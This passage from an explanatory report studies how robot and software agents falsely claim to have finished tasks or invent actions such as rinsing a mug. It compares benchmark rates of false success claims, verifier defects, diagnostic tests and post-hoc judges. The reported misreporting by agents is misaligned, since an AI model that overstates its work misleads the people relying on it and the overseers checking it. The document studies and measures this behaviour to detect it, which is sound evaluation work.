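| Report failed actions | 73.3% | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 66.7% | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The counts are too small to show that either version helped, even though the percentages in the last column improve steadily. Each row covers 60 episodes, and there was one more false claim with automatic retries than with no checks. The rate fell only because there were more failures to divide by. Only two of the 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp.

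Even perfect checks of this kind would miss some failures. The mug robot picked up the mug and set it down without dropping it, so both actions would have passed. Checking whether the mug was in the sink would have caught the failure.

### CodeActionBench: an agent that usually admits failure

The results from CodeActionBench look much better. Lyu and colleagues gave nine combinations of model and software three attempts at each of 25 tasks, always from the same starting scene. The three strongest combinations are listed below, where "basic software" means a simple program they wrote to connect models to the robot.

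| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, basic software | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Failures | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failures with a false claim of success | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Failures with a correct claim of failure | 14 (70.0%) | 14 (36.8%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| Failures with no claim | 3 (15.0%) | 11 (28.9%) | 18 (43.9%) |
| False share of success claims | 5.3% | 26.5% | 26.8% |

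GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 57 cases and was right in 54 of them. In one other case, it reported failure after completing the task.

Some of the weaker models look good on this measure because they often make no claim. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in two of its 75 attempts but made one false claim of success, so its claimed share of failures is 1.4%, far below GPT-6 Astra's. It made no claim in 70 attempts, nearly always because it had run out of tool calls or simulated time. Gemini 3.6 Flash made a claim in 37 attempts, and in 19 of those it falsely claimed success. Across all nine combinations, 70.3% of failed attempts ended without a claim.

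Evaluators should not count these silent endings as admissions of failure because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, the budget ran out before the agent could give its judgment. Evaluators could avoid the problem by asking for a final report whenever a limit stops the agent, and marking that report as forced.

### Why GPT-6 Astra scored 15% on one test and 71% on the other

GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex in both benchmarks, but falsely claimed success after 15.0% of its failures in one and 70.9% in the other.

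| | RUIBench | CodeActionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30, some with moving objects or rules about how to reach the goal | 25, of which 21 depend only on the final state |
| Feedback | Images with depth, object detection, arm and gripper readings | Images without depth, arm and gripper readings, finger contact |
| Ending | One function to declare the task done, another to give up | One function for both, with a written report and a yes-or-no claim |
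| Success rate | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| Failures | 110 | 20 |
| False claims | 78 | 3 |

Chance could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the 95% intervals don't overlap. The interval is about 5% to 36% for 3 cases out of 20, and about 62% to 79% for 78 out of 110. But both intervals are too narrow, because they treat the failures as independent. GPT-6 Astra's 20 failures in CodeActionBench came from only ten scenes, and nine of those failures came from three scenes that it never solved. RUIBench also reused each layout with 13 interfaces.

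Forced endings explain very little for GPT-6 Astra. Only three of its failures in CodeActionBench ended without a claim, and its rate of false success claims would still have been 30% if all three had ended in false claims. Forced endings matter more for Claude Opus 5. Among its failures that ended with a claim, it falsely claimed success in 48% with either kind of software. That is closer to the 82.1% for Opus 5.5 in RUIBench, although the models and tasks also differ.

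The success rates are nearly the same, so the tasks in one benchmark weren't harder overall. But the failures may have been easier to notice in CodeActionBench. In eight of the 20 failures there, there is no confirmed sign that the robot reached the right place. In RUIBench, an agent can reach the goal and still fail by making an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi or lifting a second shell when only one is allowed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fresh judge found most of Codex's false claims on 23 tasks from the final images alone.

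Feedback may also have helped. In CodeActionBench, the feedback includes which fingers are touching something and the position the arm reached. According to the prompt, this position can differ from the commanded one, and the model should "trust achieved". An agent that closed its gripper on air would therefore get a direct sign that the grasp had failed. RUIBench has no close equivalent to the finger contacts, but it supplies depth and object detection, so it isn't clear which agent had better information.

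The way an episode ends seems at least as important. In CodeActionBench, the instructions tell the agent to call the same function whether it has finished or can't continue, and to state separately whether it succeeded. Under those instructions, Codex could have reported the fallen domino and answered "no". In RUIBench, it had to choose between declaring the task done and giving up, and neither describes a nearly finished task well. The programs that agents wrote in RUIBench also couldn't call the function for giving up, though the agents could call it directly.

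Nobody has yet tested these explanations one at a time. The ending would be the easiest to isolate, by running the RUIBench tasks again with the ending from CodeActionBench and keeping the cameras, time limits and scoring the same. If false claims fell sharply, it would mean the agents had recognised many of their failures but had no good way to report them.

A third benchmark suggests that neither figure is typical. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success on 24% of the subtasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 on 39%. The denominator differs from those of both earlier figures, because it includes all attempted subtasks, even successful ones. With one of the two interfaces, GPT-6 Astra failed about 42–46% of the subtasks it attempted. If the 24% applies to that interface, the model falsely claimed success on roughly half of the subtasks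 it failed.

Software agents show similar variation between settings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of the programs they worked on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, agents that state explicitly when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. On a second benchmark, the false success rate was 44–52% in settings where only the agent could act, but 3% where an independent process could verify its actions. Easier tasks had higher rates, as with the programs in RUIBench.

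### When the verifier is wrong

All of these rates rely on the verifier. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in the programs that score three popular simulated benchmarks. A language model read each task's instruction and scoring code, proposed situations in which the two would disagree, and staged them in the simulator. A second model then checked the images. This process found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks.

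Forty of the defects were phantom successes, in which the program accepts a failure. In one task, the robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The program tested whether the gripper had received the command to open, so it reported success while the gripper was still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand. The other 21 were silent failures, in which the program rejects a success. One program rejected bottles that the robot had picked up as instructed, because they weren't at the centre of the table.

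A phantom success makes a false completion claim look true, and a silent failure makes a correct report of success count as an error. When Song and colleagues repaired the scoring programs and rescored the same episodes, up to 9.1% of the verdicts for a robot policy changed.

CodeActionBench builds on one of the three benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, which had 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures. Lyu and colleagues had already changed some of RoboTwin's scoring. For example, they accept either arm for opening a laptop and require the robot to let go of the bread it puts in a pan. Song and colleagues audited the original programs, so nobody knows how many defects remain in the changed version. GPT-6 Astra had only 20 failures, so a single defect could matter. If one of its three false claims was really a silent failure, its rate would fall from 3 in 20 (15%) to 2 in 19 (11%).

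The kitchen robot's verifier needs the same kind of test before anyone uses it to score reports. An engineer could stage three cases: a mug still held above the sink just after the command to let go, a mug that lands in the sink and bounces out, and a mug lying on its side at the bottom. The verifier should reject the first two and accept the third, unless the instruction said that the mug had to stand upright. Song and colleagues' repaired programs measure whether the gripper is still pressing on the object, and count a success only after the conditions have held for one second. These checks would catch the first case and, if the mug bounces out quickly, the second.

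## Finding out why a model invented an action

Once the episode record shows that "I rinsed it" is false, an engineer still has to find out where the rinse came from. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for errors like this:

- A prior filled a gap. In the training data, people who carry a mug to a sink often rinse it.
- The frames missed the decisive moment, so none of them shows the seconds between picking up the mug and setting it down.
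- The model encoded the evidence but didn't use it. Its internal activity registered the arm going straight to the counter, but this had no effect on the text.
- Another signal outweighed the images, such as the word "sink" in the instruction or joint angles that resemble rinsing.
- The model's own earlier words committed it to a story. Before the robot moved, it may have written "I will rinse the mug first".

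Some of these can work together. Missing frames leave a gap, for example, and a prior may determine what fills it.

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video hallucination, sorts errors by what the footage shows. An error is a dynamic distortion if the model describes a visible event but gets its order, direction or participants wrong, and a content fabrication if nothing visible supports the claim, as with the rinse. "The person is standing up" is a distortion if the person is sitting down, and a fabrication if the person never moves.

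They attribute distortion mostly to poor encoding of motion, and fabrication to priors or sounds that override the image. For example, a robot with a microphone might report a rinse because a tap was running nearby. But the category alone doesn't identify the cause. A model could report sitting down as standing up because it encoded the motion badly or because its priors favored standing up.

### Changing one input at a time

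The engineer can tell the explanations apart by rerunning the model on its saved input with one thing changed. Each version needs many runs, say 20, because the rinse may appear in only some of the reports.

| Change | If the rinse stays in the report | If the rinse disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the images | The text and the model's priors are enough to produce it | Something in the images prompted it |
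| Add frames from the decisive seconds | Missing frames weren't the only cause | The model was filling a gap |
| Reverse or shuffle the frames | The claim doesn't depend on their order | The model used the order, or the strange video disrupted it |
| Remove the instruction | The claim doesn't need the instruction | The instruction prompted it |
| Add a correct command log with no rinse in it | The model ignored the log, or something outweighed it | The log supplied missing information or overrode another signal |
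| Ask in a fresh context with the same frames | The claim doesn't need the earlier conversation | The earlier conversation contributed |

The first test is easy to misread because models often describe images they never received. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models.

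If the model still reports a rinse without any images, it can produce the claim without them, but this doesn't show that it ignored the images when it had them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats comparing answers with and without an image as only a behavioural proxy.

The wording also needs to stay the same when the image is removed. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse than when they removed the image without comment. An engineer who removes the image and adds "the camera failed, so give your best guess" has changed both the image and the instructions.

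Blank frames aren't a sufficient control either. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that stopped models from answering questions about blank images, but the trained models still sometimes answered when given a real image of the right kind that wasn't the one the question was about. For the mug robot, a second control would be frames from another episode at the same sink, in which the robot only wipes the counter.

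### When the frames miss the moment

*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when the frames skip part of a video. It has 579 questions about which of two actions came first in a video of someone handling objects, with four sets of frames for each question. In one video, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed at the start, and both have changed by the end. Four frames from the two ends don't show which changed first. Adding two frames from the middle shows the order, but adding two more from the ends doesn't. Both additions make six frames, so the number of frames can't explain a difference in the answers.

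The prompt tells the model to answer "unclear" unless the images establish the order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last three columns, the correct answer is always "unclear".

| Model | Order shown | Neither action shown | One action shown | Both shown, but not their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 98.2% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
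| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 91.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 74.4% | 6.5% | 24.4% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 16.6% |

The right frames would have prevented many of the weaker models' errors. Every open model except Gemma 4 made most of its errors when the decisive frames were missing, rather than when Feng and colleagues had added them. But a model without those frames doesn't have to invent an order, since GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did.

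Priors about the two actions can't by themselves explain why models invented an order. When open models had only the written descriptions and no images, they picked the true order 48.6–52.4% of the time, which is about chance. With frames that didn't establish the order, the answers that stayed the same after Feng and colleagues swapped the labels were right 58.0–83.9% of the time. The frames must therefore have contained hints about the order, which the models treated as conclusive.

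Feng and colleagues asked separately whether the frames established each action. Five of six models without reasoning still put the two actions in order 69–100% of the time when they had correctly answered that only one was established. Showing such a model that evidence is missing wouldn't be enough, because it can already detect the gap.

Reasoning helped a lot, but it also caused errors in some inputs where the first action ended before the first frame, so only its result was visible. Models with reasoning often inferred the action from that result, and correctly answered "unclear" only 11–57% of the time. Similarly, if a mug was already wet when the episode began, a model could falsely report that the agent had rinsed it.

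The evidence covers multiple-choice answers about human hands, not robots' written reports. Feng and colleagues also chose the frames manually, so their results don't show how often ordinary sampling misses a decisive moment.

Raising the frame rate is a poor test of this explanation. In *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025), invented actions became more common as the rate rose from one frame per second to three. A better test compares adding a few frames from the seconds in question with adding the same number from elsewhere in the episode.

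### Answers that ignore the order of the frames

If the frames do show what happened, the model may still not be using their order. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, took questions whose answers depend on order, shuffled or reversed the frames, and checked whether the answers changed:

temporal sensitivity = correct answers that the model abandons / all answers that were correct on the original video

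The 14 models scored between 1.2% and 53.7% on questions about what happens in a video. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, and GPT-5.1 scored 31.8%. On questions about whether someone carried out a procedure correctly, Gemini scored 71.9%, but eight of the models scored zero because they never changed a correct answer, no matter what happened to the frames.

The zeros are hard to interpret. These questions have only two answers, "correct" and "incorrect", so a model that always gave the same one would score zero. In addition, Yang and colleagues made the incorrect videos by shuffling the steps of a procedure. Shuffling such a video again will usually leave it incorrect, so a model that keeps its answer may well be right.

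Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to order. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B changed 28.0% of its correct answers on order-dependent questions and 9.0% on questions where order shouldn't matter. About a third of the changes on order-dependent questions may therefore be due to general disruption.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) gives three sources for the order of events a model reports when a video is reversed: the order in which such events usually happen, the position numbers attached to the frames, and the visual sequence itself. If the frames carry timestamps, an engineer should run the test twice, once with each frame keeping its original timestamp and once with the timestamps renumbered to match the reversed order.

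Playing the video backwards is a good test of a claim like "I put it in the sink", because the reversed video shows the object being taken out. It wouldn't reveal much about "I rinsed it", because a rinse played backwards still looks like a rinse.

### Evidence that the model encodes but doesn't use

A model can have a fact available internally and still give the wrong answer. Researchers look for such facts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from the model's internal activity. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a probe recovered the direction of a moving object with 99.8% accuracy from the part of the model that processes images, and with 96.5% accuracy just before the information entered the language model. The models' errors about direction must therefore have arisen later.

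Sethuraman and colleagues found that errors can also arise earlier. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe could read some signals from the image-processing stage, but its accuracy fell to chance in the late layers, which they interpret as priors overriding the evidence. For other signals, the probe's accuracy was near chance at every stage, so the model had never encoded them reliably. Camera movement was among the signals that models encoded poorly, which matters for a robot whose camera moves with it.

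The explanation may also hold for one model but not another. *ORDO* (2026) used clips of things speeding up or slowing down. In Qwen3.5-9B, a probe at an early layer could distinguish the two with 83% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance (52%). In Molmo2-8B, the same kind of probe reached at most 66%, so there was much less readable evidence for the model to fail to use.

*ORDO* also shows that a probe can find information that has almost no effect on a model's answer. Removing up to 16 of the internal directions that carried this information changed the models' answers by at most 1.2 percentage points, close to the 0.6 points from removing random directions.

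It takes an intervention to show that unused evidence matters. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, change a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. They first find frames whose internal representations stand out from the rest. From the differences between successive frames, they extract four main directions of change, and they derive four more from the text. They then split the activity at the final layer, *h*, into a part along the directions of change (*h*ₜ), a part along the text directions (*h*ₚ) and the remainder (*h*ᵣ), and recombine them with new weights:

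*h*′ = 1.2*h*ₜ + 0.5*h*ₚ + *h*ᵣ

This improved the model's answers, as expected if the model had evidence of change but was underusing it. On VidHalluc, a benchmark for errors about actions, order and scene changes, the overall score rose from 64.2 to 73.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 50.8 to 63.6 for Video-LLaVA. On the scene-ordering questions, Qwen's score rose from 59.2 to 68.2. Amplifying change alone raised it only to 61.7, and weakening the text part alone raised it to 59.8, so most of the gain required both. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by only 1.7 points on scene ordering, from a much higher starting score.

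These gains support the explanation but don't prove it. A difference between the representations of two frames shows that the model detected a change, but not that it identified the change. Lin and colleagues call the text-derived part the "prior", but it may not consist mainly of learned expectations. In the version that used frame selection alone, choosing frames at random also produced 40–48% of the gain from choosing distinctive ones. A stricter test would amplify random directions by the same amount.

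Nearly all the scores come from set questions. Written descriptions are closer to a robot's report, but Lin and colleagues discuss only one example. In it, the unmodified model described a generic flood and missed a mobile home hitting a bridge, while the adjusted model described the collision.

### Text and body readings that outweigh the images

Yang and colleagues also put false subtitles on their videos, such as "closing the door" over footage of a door opening. On questions about what happens in the video, Gemini 3 Flash kept 91.4% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 kept 82.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B kept 71.5%. Some of the subtitles were irrelevant rather than misleading, so the misleading ones probably caused more errors than these averages suggest.

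A person's confident claim can have a similar effect. Sethuraman and colleagues wrote prompts in which a supposed video expert makes a false claim about a clip and asks whether it is true. Eleven of the 12 models did worse than chance. With these prompts, replacing the video with random noise barely changed the models' output, which is strong evidence that the video had little influence. If an operator asked the mug robot "You rinsed it, right?", the engineer should repeat the test with a neutral question.

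A robot's readings of its own body can outweigh its camera images too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReViP* on a real arm controlled by the VLA π0, which had to pick up a cup and put it in a box. They closed the gripper early, so that the body readings suggested a grasp while the camera showed the cup still on the table. They then repeated the test with the body readings set to zero.

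| Body readings | Went on to the goal | Went back to the cup | Success in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

The readings clearly influenced what the arm did, since replacing them with zeros reversed its usual response. The size of the effect is less certain, because zeros are unfamiliar input for a policy trained on real readings, and that unfamiliarity may have caused some of the returns to the cup. The drop in normal success shows that the arm also needed the readings.

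Li and colleagues' proposed fix provides a second test. A separate VLM examines the scene and supplies cues such as "cream cheese is not grasped", which adjust how the VLA processes its images. In simulated tasks where the object drops, the VLA succeeded 38.6% of the time with cue strength set to zero and 65.2% of the time when it learned how strongly to apply the cues. The images must therefore have shown the drop clearly enough for the VLM to detect it.

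All of this concerns motor behaviour. Li and colleagues call the error "false completion", but the robot writes no report. They treat the robot as declaring completion when its actions stop changing much. This doesn't establish whether a VLM would write "I picked up the cup" under the same conditions. An engineer could test this by giving the VLM the same frames with the true readings, with no readings, and with readings from a successful grasp.

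### The agent's own earlier words

Captions tend to become less accurate as they go on. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026), 4.1% of the objects in the first claim of LLaVA-1.5's captions were false, rising to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. The model may increasingly follow its own text, but captions also tend to start with the most obvious objects, so later claims may be harder to get right.

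To separate the two, researchers have to change only the history. *MM-Snowball* (2026) plants a false premise in a conversation about an image, then refers back to it with pronouns like "it" and "they". Models tend to follow the false history instead of the image. For the mug robot, the equivalent would be an earlier message that mentions "the rinsed mug".

*The Cost of Failure* (2026) edits the histories of agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Deleting two failed steps from an agent's history raised its later success rate by 20.0 and 13.6 percentage points in two comparisons with unmodified histories. The comparisons were matched, so harder tasks can't explain the difference. However, the experiment measures task success, not whether an agent's reports are true.

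Adding the truth to the history can also help. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents had overlooked something they had just observed. When the history also included a description of the true state, the agents' beliefs shifted and they succeeded more often. The paper concludes that their main problem was a failure to update beliefs. But the description may also have helped just by stating the important fact plainly, so adding a log can't by itself identify the cause of a false report.

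A fresh context is the cleaner test if the request stays the same. RUIBench's fresh judge caught most of the agents' false completion claims using images the agents already had, but it was also judging a result instead of reporting its own work. For the mug robot, the fresh model should receive the original request for a report, with only the earlier conversation removed.

### What attention patterns can show

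Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each part of its input when producing a word. They are a tempting way to explain hallucinations, since one might expect an invented object to get little attention from the image. (With verbs, LLaVA-1.5 had shown the opposite pattern in Verb Mirage.)

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, measure how widely attention spreads. They divide the image into regions by type of object and calculate

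*E* = −(1 / log *C*) Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

where *C* is the number of types and *p*(*c*) is the share of the image attention that goes to type *c*. If all the attention goes to the sink, *E* is 0. If it spreads evenly over every type, *E* is 1. Invented objects tended to have higher values than real ones. Song and colleagues also adjusted the attention during generation, which reduced the number of invented objects, and tried the method on a four-legged robot that uses a VLM to choose where to walk.

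Their measure concerns objects and wouldn't transfer easily to actions. A model that reports a rinse that never happened may focus entirely on the mug and the sink, which are both there, so its attention would look normal.

Even for objects, a difference in attention between real and invented ones may come from where they appear in the caption and whether they were mentioned before. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and that the first mention of an object gets more attention than later mentions. At the same position in the caption, invented objects often received at least as much attention as real ones. Once the comparison also separated first mentions from repeats, most of the gap disappeared.

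*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) argues that attention is a cause of hallucination, because changing how much the model attends to the image and to the text changes its hallucinations. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it shows only that attention can affect the error, not that unusual attention produced it, since adjusting attention could also reduce errors that have another cause.

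### Tracing the invented rinse

Suppose the engineer runs the tests on the mug episode and gets these results:

| Input | Reports that claim a rinse |
|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 20 |
| Blank frames | 15 of 20 |
| Frames from another episode at the same sink | 14 of 20 |
| Six frames added from the decisive seconds | 3 of 20 |
| Six frames added from elsewhere | 16 of 20 |
| Instruction removed | 6 of 20 |
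| Correct command log added | 2 of 20 |
| Fresh context | 15 of 20 |

The model was probably filling a gap in the frames, and the instruction helped determine what it filled the gap with. The earlier conversation seems to have made no difference. (With 20 reports per version, the engineer should ignore small changes. Even a drop from 16 to 12 could easily be chance.)

A prior that mugs at sinks get rinsed may explain why the model invented a rinse. Chen and colleagues found with MoHallBench that a model more often accepted actions that hadn't happened when those actions were usual for the object or place. In a simulator, the engineer could replace the mug with a stapler and keep everything else the same. People rarely rinse staplers, so if the model stopped claiming a rinse, the prior would be the likely cause of the original claim.

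If the added frames had instead left the count at 16, the model would have reported a rinse despite having the evidence. The engineer could then ask it what the robot did between picking up the mug and setting it down. A correct answer would show that the model can extract the evidence when asked. A wrong answer could mean either that it never encoded the evidence or that it encoded the evidence but didn't use it. With an open model, a probe could help tell which.

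The report's other false action claim, "I put it in the sink", needs separate tests, even though it comes from the same model and the same sentence. If the last frame clearly shows the mug on the counter, missing frames can't explain that error.

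## Checking a summary before acting on it

The person who asked for the mug has to decide whether to rely on a single report, and can't run the model 160 times to find the cause of an error. What they should check depends on the kind of claim and how serious a mistake would be.

### Which evidence to look at first

From best to worst, the evidence is:

1. A measurement of the state, such as the mug's position or the weight in the sink.
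2. A command log that includes effects, such as finger contact or water flow.
3. A separate look at the images, by a person or model that hasn't read the report.
4. The agent's own word.

The order assumes that the measurement fits the claim. A scale under the sink would register a mug, but also a wet sponge.

| Claim | What to check | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a kettle" | A sharp frame | Whether the kettle is still there |
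| "I rinsed it" | Water flow, then frames from those seconds | Whether the water hit the mug, if only the flow was measured |
| "I put it in the sink" | The mug's position before and after, and when the gripper let go | Little, if the times match |
| "The task is done" | The final state, compared with the instruction | Who or what achieved it |
| "I will return to my dock" | The robot's later position | Everything, until the robot moves |

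*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that measurements add useful information to images. In a simulator, a VLM planned for a two-armed robot, and a VLA carried out its commands. The robot succeeded on 38.8% of long tasks when the planner received only images, and on 35.7% when it also received a VLM's description of the image. When that description drew on the simulator's data about which objects were touching, success rose to 52.4%. Some of this gain may have been available from the images, because adding object locations that a VLM had found in them raised success to 47.9%. The experiment tested planning, but someone checking whether a gripper is holding a mug needs the same kind of information.

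A log is most useful when a program reads it first. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of text-based agents that review files. A program works out which files' contents reached the agent, and a language model compares that result with the agent's final report, without access to the transcript. If the agent claims to have read files in full but left one of them unopened, the model labels the report an overclaim, unless the report discloses the gap. In the kitchen, a program could read the tap sensor and a model could compare the reading with "I rinsed it". The model would then only have to interpret the sentence, not work out from video whether the tap had run.

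### Judges that read the agent's own account

A model that checks an agent's work may give too much weight to what the agent wrote about it. The best evidence for this comes from text-based agents, so it applies only indirectly to robots with cameras. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, five language models read transcripts of customer-service agents and judged whether each agent had completed its task. None of the models, with any prompt, reached an AUC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones (guessing would give 0.5).

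Three of the judges rated transcripts with confident wording, such as "successfully", 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than transcripts with admissions of failure. Some gap is expected, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed, but the judges could barely tell real successes from false ones. Confident endings can't be the only cause, because removing the final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUC only from 0.576 to 0.640. Giving it the full task specification didn't help much either (0.632).

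The paper also reports an AUC of at most 0.54 on AppWorld, where the judges received only a list of the agent's calls to other software. This is much weaker evidence because the test compared false claims of success with admitted failures. A judge that correctly called every attempt incomplete would also have scored about 0.5.

A simple program that learned which words go with false successes did much better than the judges on the customer-service transcripts. When each method could flag 10% of transcripts for human review, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms. Its performance also depended on the subject matter, with an AUC of about 0.67 when it was trained on airline transcripts and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The paper recommends using such programs to choose which cases people review, and checking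 the state directly when the stakes are high.

The fresh judge in RUIBench did far better than the language models here, finding 70–81% of the agents' false completion claims. It was a newer model, had images, and didn't see the agent's earlier plans and reasoning. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered. Hiding the report from the judge is easy, though, and an engineer can measure the effect by judging the same images with and without the report.

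### FailBench: judging success from video

Models often misjudge what a recording shows, even when they haven't seen the agent's account of it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Slightly more than half of the attempts failed. Thirteen models received the instruction and the images and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

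The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.50. The table gives the mean score over 13 sources, excluding one that had no successes, and the scores for the hardest source and one of the easiest.

| Model | Mean | Mistakes staged by a person | Contact-rich assembly |
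|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian, a failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B, a failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

None of the 13 models scored above 0.60 on assembly, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully seated, a detail that can occupy a few dozen pixels. A kitchen robot would have the same difficulty judging whether a kettle is fully plugged in, but it should be much easier to judge whether a mug is on the wrong side of the sink's rim.

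The five models built to detect robot failures did no better than the general models they came from. On attempts from one source, RoboFAC-7B correctly labeled all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done nearly as well. An engineer choosing a checker should therefore ask for its error rates on successes and failures separately.

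Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the errors, mostly Gemma's, and found that Gemma tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. In one episode, the gripper dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In another, the grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera but on the table from two others, and the model relied on the first camera. It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

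They say this reading was informal, followed no fixed protocol and covered a small share of the errors. But some of the scores are consistent with what they found. One source consists of 30 scripted kitchen failures, of which Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 12 in the main test and 17 in a later run. RoboFAC-7B, however, has the opposite tendency.

Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so too little reasoning on hard cases doesn't explain its errors. This doesn't show that more reasoning would be useless, because hard cases probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

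Cropping the images helped a little. A model first received the instruction and four frames, and drew a box around the region needed to judge the outcome. The judge then received only that region. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. It raised accuracy by nearly 11 points on one simulated source but lowered it by 4.5 points on a set of attempts to move items between bins. A majority vote among the three best models gave a similar gain, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, at roughly three times the cost.

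Newer models probably do better. From the RUIBench figures, GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy would be 0.83 on Claude Code's completion claims and 0.90 on Codex's. However, Bai and colleagues excluded six tasks on which the model rejected many true completions. FailBench also used only images, although four of its sources include force or sound recordings that might have helped with the hardest cases.

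### How many false claims get past a judge

If Claude Code worked through 1,000 episodes and its claims were as reliable as in RUIBench's simulation, it would claim completion in 946 episodes, and about 246 of those claims would be false. A judge that catches 70.2% of the false claims would miss about 73. If it also rejected 10% of the 700 true claims, it would accept 630 of them. About 10% of the accepted claims would then be false, compared with 26% without the judge.

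The 10% rejection rate is an assumption. The judge in RUIBench rejected 4.6% of Claude Code's true claims, but a wider range of tasks would probably raise that figure. Here is how the result changes with the judge:

| False claims caught | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.2% | 0% | 73 | 700 | 9.5% |
| 70.2% | 10% | 73 | 630 | 10.4% |
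| 70.2% | 30% | 73 | 490 | 13.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 25 | 630 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 123 | 630 | 16.3% |
| 30% | 10% | 172 | 630 | 21.5% |

Catching more false claims matters much more here than rejecting fewer true ones. A judge that rejects a tenth of the true claims would have to catch more than 97% of the false ones to bring the share of accepted claims that are false below 1%. The judge in the last row has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the best of any model on assembly in FailBench's main test, and using it is hardly better than accepting the agent's claims unchecked.

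The result also depends on how reliable the claims were to begin with:

false share after the check = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)]

Here *f* is the share of claims that are false before the check, *c* is the share of false claims that the judge catches, and *r* is the share of true claims that it rejects. The next table keeps *c* at 70.2% and *r* at 10%. The second row uses the rough estimate from the section on completion claims for Claude Code on a real arm, and the third uses Lyu and colleagues' result for GPT-6 Astra in CodeActionBench.

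| Agent | False before the check | False after the check | Rejected claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, simulated arms | 26% | 10% | 29% |
| Claude Code, real arm (estimate) | 56% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, CodeActionBench | 5.3% | 1.8% | 72% |

Nearly a third of the accepted claims from the unreliable agent are still false. When the agent is reliable, most of the alarms are wrong, and people who keep finding the mug in the sink after an alarm may stop responding to them.

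### When to go and look

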